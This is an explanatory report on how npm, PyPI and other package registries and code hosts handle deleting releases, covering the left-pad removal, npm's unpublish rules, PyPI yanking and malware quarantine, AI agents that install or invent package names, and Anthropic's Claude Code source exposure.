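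The next day, NCSC's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), a New Zealand government alert, put the second wave at almost 500 packages. ITPro reported around 700, while Trigger.dev, a company hit by the worm, reported over 500 packages and more than 25,000 affected GitHub repositories. Trigger.dev's staff discovered the attack on 25 November, when proposed changes began closing by themselves across the company's repositories. *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, reports that Wiz was still seeing new infections some time later, though at a much lower pace.

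An attacker with stolen credentials can use version ranges to spread a malicious release. Microsoft describes another npm worm that raised only the last number of a package's version before republishing it, so ranges meant to accept bug fixes would also accept the infected release.

### AI agents as installers

AI agents that write software also install packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to software projects. Only 1.3% added a new dependency, and three-quarters of those specified a version. The 1.3% figure probably understates how much agents install, because it leaves out packages that an agent tried and discarded, which may already have run their code. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compared agents with people across 117,062 dependency changes. When agents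 added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with an already known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, more often than people did.

Language models also sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and anyone can then register the invented name and publish malware under it. The practice is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and all five models invented the same 104 names. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware.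 Churilov did not test agents, which may make fewer of these mistakes because they can look up a name before using it.

Invented package names can spread from one agent's instructions to another's. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found 237 GitHub repositories that told AI agents to run react-codeshift, a package nobody had ever published. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces the name to 47 machine-written instruction files that were added together in October 2025 and then copied by other people. Eriksen registered the name with an empty package before an attacker could. The package was downloaded about 74 times on the first day, mostly by mirrors and scanners, and then one to four times a day. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the instructions. This is plausible because downloads of unused packages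 normally drop to zero after the first day, but the counts alone can't confirm it.

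## What did the left-pad removal change at npm?

Removing an old release can break software that depends on it. Until March 2016, npm authors could unpublish a package (delete it from the registry) regardless of its age or how many projects depended on it. npm wrote most of its current rules on unpublishing after one author unpublished 273 packages in a day.

### The dispute over the name kik

Azer Koçulu, a programmer in Oakland, California, had an npm package named kik. Kik was also a messaging app with over 200 million users, and the company that owned it wanted to publish its own package. The company asked Koçulu to give up the name. He refused, and a company representative asked npm for help.

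npm gave its side in a post that week, *kik, left-pad, and npm*. It had a procedure for such disputes and awarded the name to the company, on the grounds that many people typing `npm install kik` would expect something connected with the app. The decision didn't delete anything. Under the procedure the old releases normally stay on the registry and the new owner starts from a higher version number, so projects that use the old code keep getting it. npm called this an editorial choice and not a ruling on trademarks.

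Koçulu no longer wanted to be on npm, and npm's chief executive, Isaac Schlueter, supplied a command to delete all of Koçulu's packages. On Tuesday 22 March 2016, Koçulu ran it, removing kik and 272 others without warning the developers who used them. Techdirt's *Namespaces, Intellectual Property, Dependencies And A Big Giant Mess* reprints Koçulu's explanation that npm had turned out to be "someone's private land" where companies had more power than people. Koçulu added that the removal was not a knee-jerk action. Shortly after 2:30 that afternoon, Pacific time, hundreds of npm installations a minute began to fail.

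### Why eleven lines of code stopped so many builds

The main cause was a package called left-pad, which adds spaces or zeros to the left of text until it reaches a chosen length, so that 7 becomes 007. Its code was eleven lines long, and most programmers could have rewritten it in a few minutes. According to *How one developer just broke Node, Babel and thousands of projects* (2016), a report in The Register, it had 2,486,696 downloads in the previous month.

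Few of the developers affected had chosen to use left-pad. Babel, a widely used tool that converts new JavaScript into code that older browsers can run, depended on a package called line-numbers, which depended on left-pad. If the registry can't supply a package in the dependency tree, however small, the installer stops with an error. Someone who tried to install Babel on the afternoon of the removal therefore got an error about a package they had probably never heard of.

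Another developer, Cameron Westland, published a working copy of left-pad within ten minutes. left-pad's open-source licence allowed this, and npm let anyone take over an abandoned name as long as they used new version numbers. The errors continued because Westland's copy was version 1.0.0 and line-numbers required exactly 0.0.3. Requiring an exact version protects a project from faulty new releases, but here it also blocked a working replacement.

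Westland couldn't publish the copy as 0.0.3 because npm never accepts the same version number twice. Only npm could restore 0.0.3, and it had to use a backup. It announced the plan at 4:05, finished at 4:55, and estimated that the whole disruption lasted 2.5 hours. Companies with a mirror that ignored deletions could probably keep building throughout.

### Restoring a package against its author's wish

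npm had never before restored a release that its author had unpublished. Laurie Voss, npm's chief technology officer, acknowledged that this set the interests of npm's users against the wishes of one author, and wrote that "we picked the needs of the many".

npm didn't need Koçulu's agreement to copy the code. The licence on left-pad let anyone republish it. npm's terms of service at the time distinguished between two permissions. An author who uploaded a package gave npm a special licence to distribute it, which ended once the last copy had disappeared from npm's systems. An open-source licence could continue after that, and could allow npm or anyone else to publish the code again.

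Koçulu kept the code and moved it to GitHub, but he lost control over what people got when they installed "left-pad 0.0.3". Control of that name was what mattered to the projects that depended on left-pad, and the episode showed that npm had it. In this respect, Koçulu's complaint about private land was accurate. But npm used its control to give people exactly the code they had been installing the day before, so it is hard to say that npm took something from them.

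The removal also left 273 package names open to anyone. An attacker could have claimed one, published malware under a higher version number, and reached every project whose version range accepted it. According to npm, other developers took over the names within minutes, republishing the original code or uploading dummy packages to keep attackers out, and then agreed to hand the names to npm. This was lucky, because npm's rules would not have stopped an attacker from claiming the names first.

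### The rules since March 2016

npm apologised the following week and published new rules, which it has since changed several times.

| Date | When an author can unpublish without help | What happens in other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2016 | Always | Not applicable |
| March 2016 | The version is less than 24 hours old | Support staff remove it only if no other installation would break |
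| By November 2018 | The version is less than 72 hours old (and, by January 2020 at the latest, no public package depends on it) | Support staff decide |
| January 2020 | As before, or at any age if the package has no public dependents, fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and a single owner | Support staff decide |
| 2026 | The same conditions | npm recommends deprecating the package |

Under npm's March 2016 rules, authors could remove a version within 24 hours of publishing it, even if other packages depended on it. npm gave the example of an author who releases version 1.0.0 of a package with around two million downloads a month, finds a serious vulnerability in it an hour later, and can remove it immediately.

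After 24 hours, the author had to write to npm's support staff, who checked whether the removal would break anyone's installation. If it would, they refused, and the author could either hand the package to someone else or persuade the owners of dependent packages to stop using it. Staff could also consider whether a replacement was available. In one of npm's examples, most dependents accept any release compatible with 1.0.0, so support agrees to delete 1.0.0 once the author publishes a repaired 1.0.1. InfoQ's *Npm Updates Policy on Removing Packages* pointed out that these rules would have blocked the removal of left-pad, because it was more than a day old and had many dependents.

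If an author removed every version of a package, npm would put a security placeholder under its name, an empty package that stops anyone else from claiming the name without asking support. But npm didn't add placeholders when it removed spam. npm's *Incident report* (2018) describes how, on 6 January 2018, a staff member mistook the author floatdrop for a spammer and removed the account and all 102 of its packages, some of them heavily used. Other users claimed 11 of the names before npm had restored everything. Ten of the new packages were exact copies of the originals, and the eleventh contained text from the Bible. The new limits on authors could not have prevented this disruption, because npm's own staff caused it. npm then blocked the reuse of deleted names for 24 hours.

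According to that report, authors still had 24 hours to unpublish. The limit is 72 hours in the manual that npm issued with version 6.5.0 of its client in November 2018, so npm extended it sometime between the two documents.

The changes of January 2020 automated decisions that support staff had been making by hand. npm (2020) explained in *Changes to npm Unpublish Policy* that requests to remove older packages were the most common kind its support staff received, and that many of them already met the three conditions. It based the limit of 300 downloads on experience. It required a single owner as a precaution, because no person would be checking the request. Authors whose requests didn't meet the conditions could still write to support.

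The current policy keeps the same conditions, but npm now recommends deprecating packages that don't meet them. It invites authors to contact support only if their package qualifies and the unpublish command fails. Authors can't undo a removal, and if they remove every version of a package, they must wait 24 hours before publishing anything under that name.

npm's pages are unclear about when the 72 hours begin. npm's *Unpublishing packages from the registry* counts them from the "initial publish", and the policy applies them to "newly created packages", whereas the 2018 manual counted from the publication of each version. If the newer wording is meant literally, an hour-old release of a five-year-old package gets no grace period and must meet all three conditions. For a popular package this makes little difference, since its dependents would normally block the removal anyway.

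### Deprecation as the fallback

Deprecating a release leaves it available but attaches a warning. If B 0.0.2 has a bug, its developer can type `npm deprecate b@0.0.2 "Wrong dates in leap years, use 0.0.3"`, and anyone who installs 0.0.2 will see that message. The developer can also deprecate the whole package, which removes it from the search results on npm's website, but builds that need it keep working. npm calls this "a good compromise between reliability and author control".

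Deprecation is a reasonable compromise for ordinary bugs and for packages whose author has lost interest. But the warning appears during installation, and on a build server it may go into a log that nobody reads. If a release contains malicious code, the code may run before the user sees the warning. Deprecation also doesn't protect a leaked password, because the tarball stays on the registry, where anyone can open it.

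### Three cases under the present rules

If a package is an hour old and nobody uses it, its developer can unpublish it with one command. The number of owners and downloads doesn't matter this early, so a few downloads by mirrors and scanners won't prevent the removal, though the mirrors may keep their copies.

Now suppose that B is a week old, with 40,000 downloads a week and 30 public packages that depend on it. The developer can't unpublish it, because it fails the tests for both downloads and dependents, but can publish a repaired release and deprecate the bad one. Under the rules of March 2016, support staff might have deleted the bad release once all 30 dependents could use the repaired one. This option isn't in the current policy, although npm's staff can still remove a release that they judge malicious.

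Finally, suppose that B is an hour old and one public package already depends on it. The developer can't unpublish B, even if the other package has no users. The rules of March 2016 would have allowed it. Today the developer has to ask the other package's owner to drop B, and an owner who doesn't respond can delay the removal indefinitely. If the developer owns both packages, they can remove the other one first, unless B also depends on it.

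npm counts only dependents in its public registry. A company's private software doesn't count, even if the company has relied on a package for years. npm discussed this in 2016 using an invented package, superfoo, which had no public dependents but which a consultancy used in its private applications. When superfoo's author insisted on removing it, support staff deprecated it instead. The consultancy saw the warning, republished the code under another name and carried on.

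The automatic rule of 2020 gives such a company less protection. If the consultancy's build server installs superfoo 20 times a day, npm counts 140 downloads a week, well below the limit of 300. An author who is the only owner can now delete the package without speaking to anyone, and the consultancy may find out when its next build fails. If the consultancy uses a caching proxy, npm will count even fewer downloads, but the cached copy may keep the builds working.

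### The "everything" package

When an author wants to unpublish a package, npm checks only whether other public packages depend on it. It counts dependents that nobody has ever installed but not private users, however much they rely on the package. At the end of December 2023, a group of programmers published a package that depended on every other public package on npm, which blocked other authors from unpublishing theirs.

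*The package that broke npm (accidentally)* (2024), by a group member who goes by uncenter, describes how they did it. About ten years earlier, another member, PatrickJS, had made a smaller package called `everything`, and a Twitter post prompted the group to update it. The group found by testing that npm accepts at most 800 dependencies per package, so they divided more than 2.5 million package names among 3,246 small packages, listed those in five larger ones, and made `everything` depend on the five. npm limited how fast they could publish, so the uploads took more than a day.

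For each package, the group had written the accepted version as `*`, which matches every version. npm didn't let authors unpublish a version that another public package depended on, so authors across the registry could no longer unpublish anything. They began to complain to the group, which hadn't expected this and couldn't reverse it. Aboukhadijeh (2024), in *When "Everything" Becomes Too Much*, reproduced an apology in which PatrickJS explained that the group couldn't unpublish its own packages either, because other packages depended on them. Publishing a newer version didn't help, because the old one still counted as a dependent.

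The group wrote to npm and GitHub over the New Year holiday and got a reply only on the night of 2 January. GitHub then told SC Media (2024) that the project had broken its rules against disrupting other users, that authors could again remove packages that met the usual conditions, and that it was taking the group's packages down. In its statement, GitHub didn't say whether it had changed how npm treats `*` or had only dealt with these packages. PatrickJS and uncenter had suggested that npm should either ignore dependents that use `*` or stop accepting `*` in published packages.

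npm had seen this before. Within days of the new rules in March 2016, some users published packages that depended on the whole registry, so that every package would have at least one dependent. Some npm users worried that nobody could then unpublish anything after the first 24 hours. npm's *on dependency squatter packages* (2016) replied that these packages broke the terms of use and therefore weren't valid dependents. npm could say this in 2016 because its support staff judged every removal after the first 24 hours. By 2023 software was counting the dependents, and it counted invalid ones too until somebody at GitHub intervened.

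The group saw its project as a joke, and one member, Evan Boehs, argued that they had in effect tested npm's rules on npm's behalf. A critic, Matt Lucock, called this "reckless negligence" and objected that the group was blaming npm's rules for its own abuse of the registry. Lucock was probably right about who caused the trouble, but Boehs also described a more serious risk. If someone accidentally publishes a package containing private information, an attacker can stop them from removing it by publishing another package that depends on it. This would take one free account and a few minutes. npm's privacy team can deal with such a case, but mirrors would copy the file while the author waited for a reply.

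### Authors' and users' claims

npm accepted in 2016 that authors feel they own their code and that "being able to remove it is a part of that ownership". Many of them also get little else in return. MacWright (2019) argues that companies build on the work of open-source authors and pay them nothing, so that what the authors gain is power, including the power to delete a project. MacWright then doubts whether they have even this, because npm will intervene to protect the interests of companies.

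The left-pad removal also affected open-source projects. Voss counted several thousand among those repaired, and many of their maintainers were presumably unpaid as well. They had used left-pad under a licence that allowed it and had no reason to expect it to disappear. Users' claim to stable builds seems stronger than an author's wish to protest, especially when the author has already given everyone permission to copy the code.

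Authors who want to correct a mistake have a much better claim, and they are also more common. In 2018 npm wrote that deletion requests took up most of its support team's time in a typical week, and that many came from people who had published a test package or had uploaded private code by accident. The limits on age, downloads and dependents let most such people remove their package if they act quickly. But the limits apply whatever the reason for removal, so npm refuses an author who has published customers' records in a package with one dependent, just as it refuses an author with a grievance. PyPI has left its authors much freer to delete releases, but this has led to broken builds like those that followed the jaxlib deletions.

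npm's rules also leave an angry author with other ways to cause disruption. Koçulu could not unpublish left-pad today but could publish an empty new version of it, and projects with an open version range would install that at their next build.

The rule can prevent a removal that both the author and the users want. On 8 September 2025 an attacker took over the npm account of Josh Junon, who maintained several very popular packages, and published versions that redirected cryptocurrency payments. One of the packages, color, had about 32 million downloads a week. fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised* (2025) quotes Junon, who had by then waited almost two hours for a reply from npm. A second maintainer still had access to some of the packages and had published clean versions over the bad ones, but as far as Junon knew could not withdraw the malicious releases. If npm's limits stopped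 the second maintainer, the releases stayed on the registry until npm's staff acted because the packages had so many dependents, which was also the reason to remove the releases quickly.

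## How do other registries and code hosts handle deletion?

PyPI lets owners delete a file, a release or a whole project at any time, without npm's limits on age, downloads or dependents. Several other registries don't let owners delete anything.

### Yanking on PyPI

Suppose B's developer also publishes a Python version of B on PyPI, and release 0.0.2 gets leap years wrong. If the developer deletes 0.0.2, new users avoid the bug, but any project that requires exactly 0.0.2 will fail at its next fresh installation. The Python Enhancement Proposal that introduced yanking (2019) points out that these projects' users had followed best practice by naming an exact version.

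Yanking hides a release without deleting it. According to PyPI's *Yanking*, an installer ignores a yanked release unless a project asks for that exact version and nothing else matches.

| What the project asks for | After the developer yanks 0.0.2 | After the developer deletes 0.0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any version of B | 0.0.1 | 0.0.1 |
| Exactly 0.0.2 | 0.0.2 | An error |
| 0.0.2 or later | An error | An error |

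The developer can attach a reason, which PyPI displays on the release's page and passes to installers. PyPI suggests yanking releases that don't install, break a compatibility promise or contain a security flaw. Yanking is a poor response to malicious code, because projects that require that exact release keep installing it. It doesn't help with a leaked password either, since anyone can still download the file. PyPI yanks only whole releases, so if just the Windows wheel of B 0.0.2 is broken, the developer has to yank the working files too or delete the one wheel.

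### The attempt to limit deletion

Woodruff and Challande (2024), in *PEP 763*, proposed that PyPI should stop owners from deleting anything more than 72 hours old. They listed four deletions that had broken other people's software:

- In July 2022 the maintainer of atomicwrites deleted the project to get rid of its "critical" label on PyPI, without realising that this would also delete every earlier release. Projects such as pytest, a popular testing tool, stopped installing until PyPI's administrators restored the package with the maintainer's consent.
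- In April 2023 the owners of codecov deleted it after a long deprecation period. Many users had never seen the warnings, which appeared in the logs of their build servers. The owners then created the project again with a single new release, so projects that named an old one stayed broken.
- In June 2023 the maintainer of python-sonarqube-api deleted every release before 2.0.2, and later rewrote the version history in the source repository, which made it hard for users to see what had changed.
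- In June 2024 PySimpleGUI changed its licence and deleted nearly all of its earlier releases. Users had been downloading it about 25,000 times a day.

A 72-hour limit would probably have prevented all four. Under the proposal, each file would have its own 72-hour limit, and an owner could delete a release only if every file in it was still within that limit. Owners could still delete pre-releases, such as test versions, at any age, and PyPI's administrators could still delete anything.

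Woodruff and Challande considered conditions like npm's and rejected them. PyPI can't reliably count a package's dependents, because many Python packages determine their dependencies by running code at build time. The "everything" package had also shown that a stranger could block a package's deletion by depending on it. Download counts were a poor test too, because a package with few users may still be essential to them. Woodruff and Challande also argued that preventing deletion helps security, because attackers can't cover their tracks by deleting their own malware and investigators can get samples of it.

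The main objection concerned storage. PyPI limits the size of each file and of each project, and a project with large compiled wheels can reach its limit. The owner can ask the administrators for more space, but a participant in the *PEP 763* discussion wrote that the administrators sometimes delay or refuse such requests. Deleting old files makes room immediately, while yanking them doesn't, because yanked files still count towards the limit. Another participant argued that a package disappearing does less damage than its author being unable to publish, because users can keep their own copies of a published package but can do nothing about an unpublished one. This argument applies better to large companies, which often have a caching proxy, than to a volunteer whose build server installs everything directly from PyPI.

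In the *PEP 763* thread, William Woodruff first replied that the proposal would reduce administrators' work because they would no longer have to repair accidental deletions. Woodruff later conceded that their total workload would grow, since projects short of space would need help. Participants suggested excluding yanked files from the storage limit, giving verified organisations more space, or letting owners mark old files as "pending deletion" so that installers could warn users before the files were deleted.

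One participant also thought that a release containing leaked credentials or personal data might be better deleted than yanked. The participant was willing to accept limits on owners once the storage problem was solved, since administrators could still delete such releases, but asked for a confidential way to request a deletion. Another replied that owners need an administrator's help with a leaked file anyway, because PyPI keeps deleted files in storage. The limit would therefore have made fairly little difference to these owners, although removing the listing makes a file harder for a casual visitor to find.

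Donald Stufft, who would have decided on the proposal, favoured limits on deletion in general but couldn't imagine accepting one while projects still had to delete files to free up storage. The proposal was withdrawn in September 2025, and owners kept their power to delete. The official reason, recorded in the *PEP 763* thread, was that Woodruff had come to think PyPI should set its own deletion policy outside the formal proposal process. Stufft disagreed about the process, but the storage problem would probably have stopped the proposal anyway.

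### Who can take a deleted name

Deleting a whole project also gives up its name. Another forum thread, *Delete an existing project on pypi and then create one*, reproduces PyPI's warning to owners that any other user can then take the name and publish new releases under it, as long as their filenames don't match the old ones.

As with the names that Koçulu freed on npm, a stranger could register B and publish a malicious 0.0.3. Projects that ask for exactly 0.0.2 are safer, but the warning mentions filenames, not version numbers, so the stranger could perhaps publish another 0.0.2 as a type of wheel that the developer never uploaded. A lockfile with hashes would block that file. In 2024 the security company JFrog named the takeover of a deleted package's name "revival hijack" and counted about 22,000 packages that were open to it.

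A developer who has lost interest in B can avoid the problem by yanking its releases instead of deleting the project, because the same account then keeps the name.

### Why PyPI closed old releases to new files

A Python release often contains several wheels, for different operating systems and versions of Python. Until July 2026, an owner, or anyone who had stolen the owner's credentials, could add another wheel to a release years after publishing it. PyPI's ban on reusing filenames didn't prevent this, because a new wheel has a new filename. An attacker could have added a malicious wheel to B 0.0.1, and pip might have chosen it even for a project that had been pinned to 0.0.1 for years, unless the project also checked hashes.

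PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that PyPI staff knew of no attack that had added files to an old release, and thought attackers hadn't noticed they could do this. The idea dates from January 2024 but stalled because some projects add wheels to an existing release when a new version of Python comes out. Discussion resumed in March 2026, after attackers compromised two popular packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx.

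PyPI's staff then measured how many projects the rule would affect. Of the 15,000 most popular projects, only 56 had added a wheel for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old. *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* gives a broader count that covers every kind of file and all releases since the start of 2025. In that count, 1,295 projects had added a file at least 14 days after a release, and 2,478 had done so after at least one day. A one-day limit would have closed each release 13 days sooner but disrupted about twice as many projects. People at a Python packaging meeting in 2026 broadly agreed that authors could publish a new version instead, and the change took effect after PyPI's developers merged it on 8 July.

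The rule also makes it easier to clean up after an attack, because it stops attackers from adding a malicious wheel to an old release with ten clean ones, which would be hard to label as either safe or compromised. But an attacker with stolen credentials can still publish a new release or add files to one less than 14 days old. A project that publishes every week always has a release that recent. PyPI advises against relying on the rule for now, because installers have no standard way to check whether a release is closed.

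In *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, several developers reported that the rule broke their tests, which repeatedly upload the same old version to PyPI's separate registry for practice uploads.

### Five other registries

Woodruff and Challande compared 13 registries in 2024 and found that only four, those for Python, Ruby, Perl and Lua, let authors delete freely. The table covers Ruby's registry and four others: crates.io for the Rust language, NuGet for Microsoft's .NET, Maven Central for Java, and the Go module mirror, the Google-run proxy described earlier.

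| Registry | Can the owner delete? | Do the files stay available? | Can anyone reuse the name or number? | Who can override? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io | A whole package, if it is new or little used | After a yank, yes; after a deletion, no | A yanked number, no; the 2024 proposal left deleted names undecided | The crates.io team |
| RubyGems | Yes, one version at a time | No | The number, no | The RubyGems.org team |
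| NuGet | No, only hide a version | Yes, to anyone who names the exact version | The number, no | The NuGet team |
| Maven Central | No | Yes | The number, no | The published rule has no exceptions |
| Go module mirror | No, only retract a version | Usually | Different code under an old number fails the hash check | The Go team |

On PyPI and crates.io, a yanked release remains available for download, and Cargo, Rust's installer, keeps using one that is already in a project's lockfile. In Ruby, the `gem yank` command deletes the release, and since April 2015 it has also deleted the file. Yanking a gem still doesn't make a leaked password safe, because RubyGems notifies several hundred other services when someone publishes a package. According to the command's help text, authors should change any exposed password immediately because automatic downloads follow each upload.

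Rust moved in the opposite direction from npm. Its registry, crates.io, didn't let owners delete packages, but in August 2024 its team accepted a proposal to allow it. Rust's reasons were that people publish things by accident, test the registry or upload private content. According to *crates.io* (Bieniek, 2025), an owner can now delete a package within 72 hours of publishing it. After that, an owner can delete it only if it has a single owner, no dependents on crates.io and fewer than 500 downloads for each month since its publication. The original proposal set the download limit at 100 per month.

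Rust's download test differs from npm's, which counts only the past week. Read literally, the Rust rule lets a five-year-old package pass with up to 30,000 total downloads, even if they all came last month. A package that private companies have recently started using could therefore pass.

NuGet and Maven Central prioritize stable builds. Microsoft's *Deleting packages* explains that permanent deletion would break every project that depends on the package. Owners can "unlist" a version, which removes it from search results, but anyone who names the exact version can still install it. Some projects that accept a range of versions may also install it if it is the newest one that fits. NuGet treats a delete request from an owner's program as a request to unlist.

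Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, does not remove or change published components, according to its *Immutability of Published Components*. It defends this policy with an example in *Can I change, modify, delete, remove, or update a component on Central?*. Suppose a program works around a bug in a mathematics library. If the library's author quietly corrects the bug in the same version, the workaround introduces a new error into the program's calculations. The correction would also reach only some users, because Java's build tools download each version once and don't check it again. Sonatype says that even CARE, its policy for emergency fixes, leaves existing releases unchanged.

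Registry staff can usually delete packages that owners can't, so authors and users can still lose them. According to Rust Forge, the Rust project's handbook, staff who want to remove a Rust package completely have to delete it from the database, the index and the file storage, then clear the content delivery network's cache. NuGet's team removes malware and copyright violations without discussion. Microsoft's policy is to notify the owner, but it doesn't promise to do so in advance. Aaron Stannard's *So Microsoft Deleted Some of Our Packages From NuGet.org Without Notice* describes how he learned only afterwards that two packages from the Akka.NET project had disappeared.

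Deleting a source repository often leaves its versions on the Go mirror, so the Go team's *Go Module Mirror, Index, and Checksum Database* advises authors to retract a bad version, which hides it from Go's tools. To do this, an author publishes a newer version containing the retraction, so an author who has deleted the repository must first set it up again. If the mirror can't find a suitable licence for a version, it stores only a temporary copy, but the version's hash stays in Google's public database. In 2024 the Go team wrote that it didn't accept requests to remove stored versions. The page no longer includes that sentence, and the team dealt with the malicious versions that Bae and Yagemann reported.

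### Copies of source repositories

Deleting code from a public repository is harder than it looks because nearly all such repositories use Git, a program that records every saved change, called a commit. If a developer commits a password and then removes it in the next commit, anyone can still read it in the history.

The developer can rewrite the history to leave out the bad commit, but everyone who cloned the repository before then has a full copy of the old history, which GitHub can't change. GitHub itself may still show the old commit to anyone who knows its hash. A fork, which is another user's copy of the repository on GitHub, can keep the commit too. GitHub stores a repository and its forks as one network, and in 2024 the security company Truffle Security showed that people could read commits from a deleted fork through the original repository.

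Archives also copy public source code. Software Heritage, a non-profit project started by the French research institute Inria, collects it from GitHub and many other places so that it survives if the original disappears. This helps researchers and anyone whose software depends on abandoned code. An author who wants something removed has to ask the archive separately.

### Why a leaked credential has to be revoked

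Revoking a leaked credential, such as the password in B 0.0.2, makes every copy useless. If the owner only deletes it, anyone who has already copied it can still use it. Deletion may even make things worse if the owner thinks it has solved the problem.

Many owners apparently never revoke exposed credentials. In 2025 GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for credentials, reported that 70% of the valid credentials it had found in public GitHub repositories in 2022 still worked more than two years later. One likely reason is that replacing a credential means updating every program that uses it, while deleting a line from a file takes a few seconds. The figure doesn't show how many of the credentials had been misused, and some may have given access to nothing important.

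Logs are seldom enough to determine whether someone has used a leaked credential. RubyGems.org discovered a bug that could have exposed an older type of publishing key for years. It found no sign of misuse, but its access logs covered only a small part of that period, so it revoked every key of that type. Someone with such a key could have published new versions of a package, yanked existing ones or made themselves an owner. Revoking the keys prevents further use, but package owners still have to check for releases a thief might already have published.

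### The Claude Code source exposure

Source code has no equivalent of revocation, as Anthropic discovered after publishing version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its AI programming tool, on npm on 31 March 2026. The package contained a 59.8-megabyte source map, a debugging file that connects the compact code users run to the original source. According to TechSpot, people could use it to reconstruct about 512,000 lines of code that Anthropic had meant to keep private. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) recounts that Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, soon noticed the file.

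In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed the exposure and called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Anthropic said the release exposed no customer data or credentials. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said the company's publishing process included some manual steps and staff had missed one. Anthropic withdrew the release from npm, but copies of the code had appeared on GitHub within hours.

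Anthropic had no credential to revoke, so it used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners ask a website to remove infringing copies. Since 2014 GitHub has generally required copyright owners to examine and name each fork separately. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* explains that this is because a fork may differ from the original in important ways. GitHub makes an exception for large networks of forks. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that GitHub disabled this entire network, more than 8,100 repositories, because it had more than 100 repositories and Anthropic had stated that most of the forks infringed as much as the original.

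The takedown also removed forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository, which contained examples and documentation but none of the leaked source. One developer, known as Theo, had changed only a single instruction file. Cherny said that removing these forks was unintentional and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it. Anthropic then reduced its request to one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which reproduces a report from PCMag. This dropped about 8,000 repositories from the request, though it isn't clear how many contained leaked code.

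An earlier exposure was much easier to contain. In February 2025, an early version of Claude Code also exposed its source, and Anthropic removed it. A notice GitHub (2025) published the next month covered a network of only 15 repositories, and Anthropic had identified all the forks it knew of.

The 2026 takedowns made exact copies harder to find but worked less well against adaptations. One programmer used AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming languages, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that this version stayed available. Whether such a rewrite infringes copyright may depend on how closely it follows the original, but competitors could study the design either way.

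## How are malicious packages taken down, and how long does it take?

Anthropic could ask GitHub to remove its code because it owned the copyright and knew what had leaked. Malware publishers usually want their packages to stay online, so someone else has to notice the malware and the registry's staff have to remove it.

Suppose a thief steals the publishing token of B's developer and uploads B 0.0.4, which copies every password it can find. The table shows what usually happens next.

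| Step | Who acts | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Security companies and researchers, and on npm also the registry | Whoever runs the scanner |
| Report | Anyone with an account | The registry's staff |
| Quarantine (on PyPI) | Staff, or software after enough trusted reports | The project's owners, researchers and staff |
| Review | Staff | Sometimes the owners |
| Removal | Staff | Anyone who then tries to install the release |
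| Account suspension | Staff | The account holder |
| Placeholder package (on npm) | Staff | Anyone who looks up the name |
| Public advisory | GitHub and other database operators | Anyone whose tools check the database |

### From the first alarm to removal

PyPI leaves much of the search for malware to outsiders. According to PyPI's report on two attacks in March 2026, people create 700 to 800 new projects there every day, and independent researchers scan the registry and report malware through priority channels. npm scans for malware itself, but known malware can still get through. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September Aikido found an already documented worm in four new npm releases.

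Automatic scanners find malware that people have missed. *MALGUARD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) checked 64,348 new PyPI packages over five weeks and found 113 malicious ones that were previously unknown. The researchers reported them, and PyPI removed 109. But scanners go out of date quickly. One common type of detector, trained on malware from 2021 and 2022, caught 80% of the malicious samples from those years but only 53% of those from 2024.

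False alarms are the other difficulty, because staff have to check each one. In *CHASE*, Toda and Mori (2026) tested a group of AI agents that caught 98.4% of 500 malicious packages and wrongly flagged two of 2,500 harmless ones. The agents took a median of 4.5 minutes per package. At that rate, one server would need about 56 hours to check a day's new PyPI projects, so PyPI would need about three servers for those alone, and more for new releases of existing projects.

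Anyone logged in to PyPI can report a package with a button on its project page. The button replaced reports by email, according to PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024). PyPI also lets selected researchers, called Observers, submit reports from their own software.

The next step is quarantine, which PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes. Until August 2024, administrators' main tool was deleting the whole project, which they could rarely undo. Quarantine removes the project from the index that pip reads and stops its owner from changing it, but an administrator can reverse this. It is stricter than yanking because other projects can't install a quarantined package even if they request an exact version, such as B 0.0.4.

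By the end of 2024, administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one. Its owner had obfuscated the code, which PyPI forbids, and fixed this when asked. So few mistakes is encouraging, but administrators had chosen all of these projects by hand. PyPI has since added automatic quarantine, which takes effect when enough trusted reporters flag a project. One rule that PyPI considered in 2024 would have required reports from either two Observers or one Observer and one ordinary user, so that no user could block a project alone.

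Registry staff review the suspected package's code. If the whole project is malicious, they delete it and often ban the name. A hijacked package is harder to handle because its earlier releases are harmless. Staff have to contact the real developer, delete only the malicious release, and revoke the stolen token. Suspending an account does little against an attacker who can open another for free, and if the account belongs to a victim, suspension also locks out the person best placed to help.

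According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI still had only one full-time safety employee in 2026, supported by volunteer administrators and outside reporters.

npm's staff follow a similar course. After removing a package that was malicious from the start, they usually put a security placeholder under its name, so anyone who installs the package later gets a harmless file. For a hijacked package such as B, they remove the bad release and leave the rest.

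### Why people who installed the package may hear nothing

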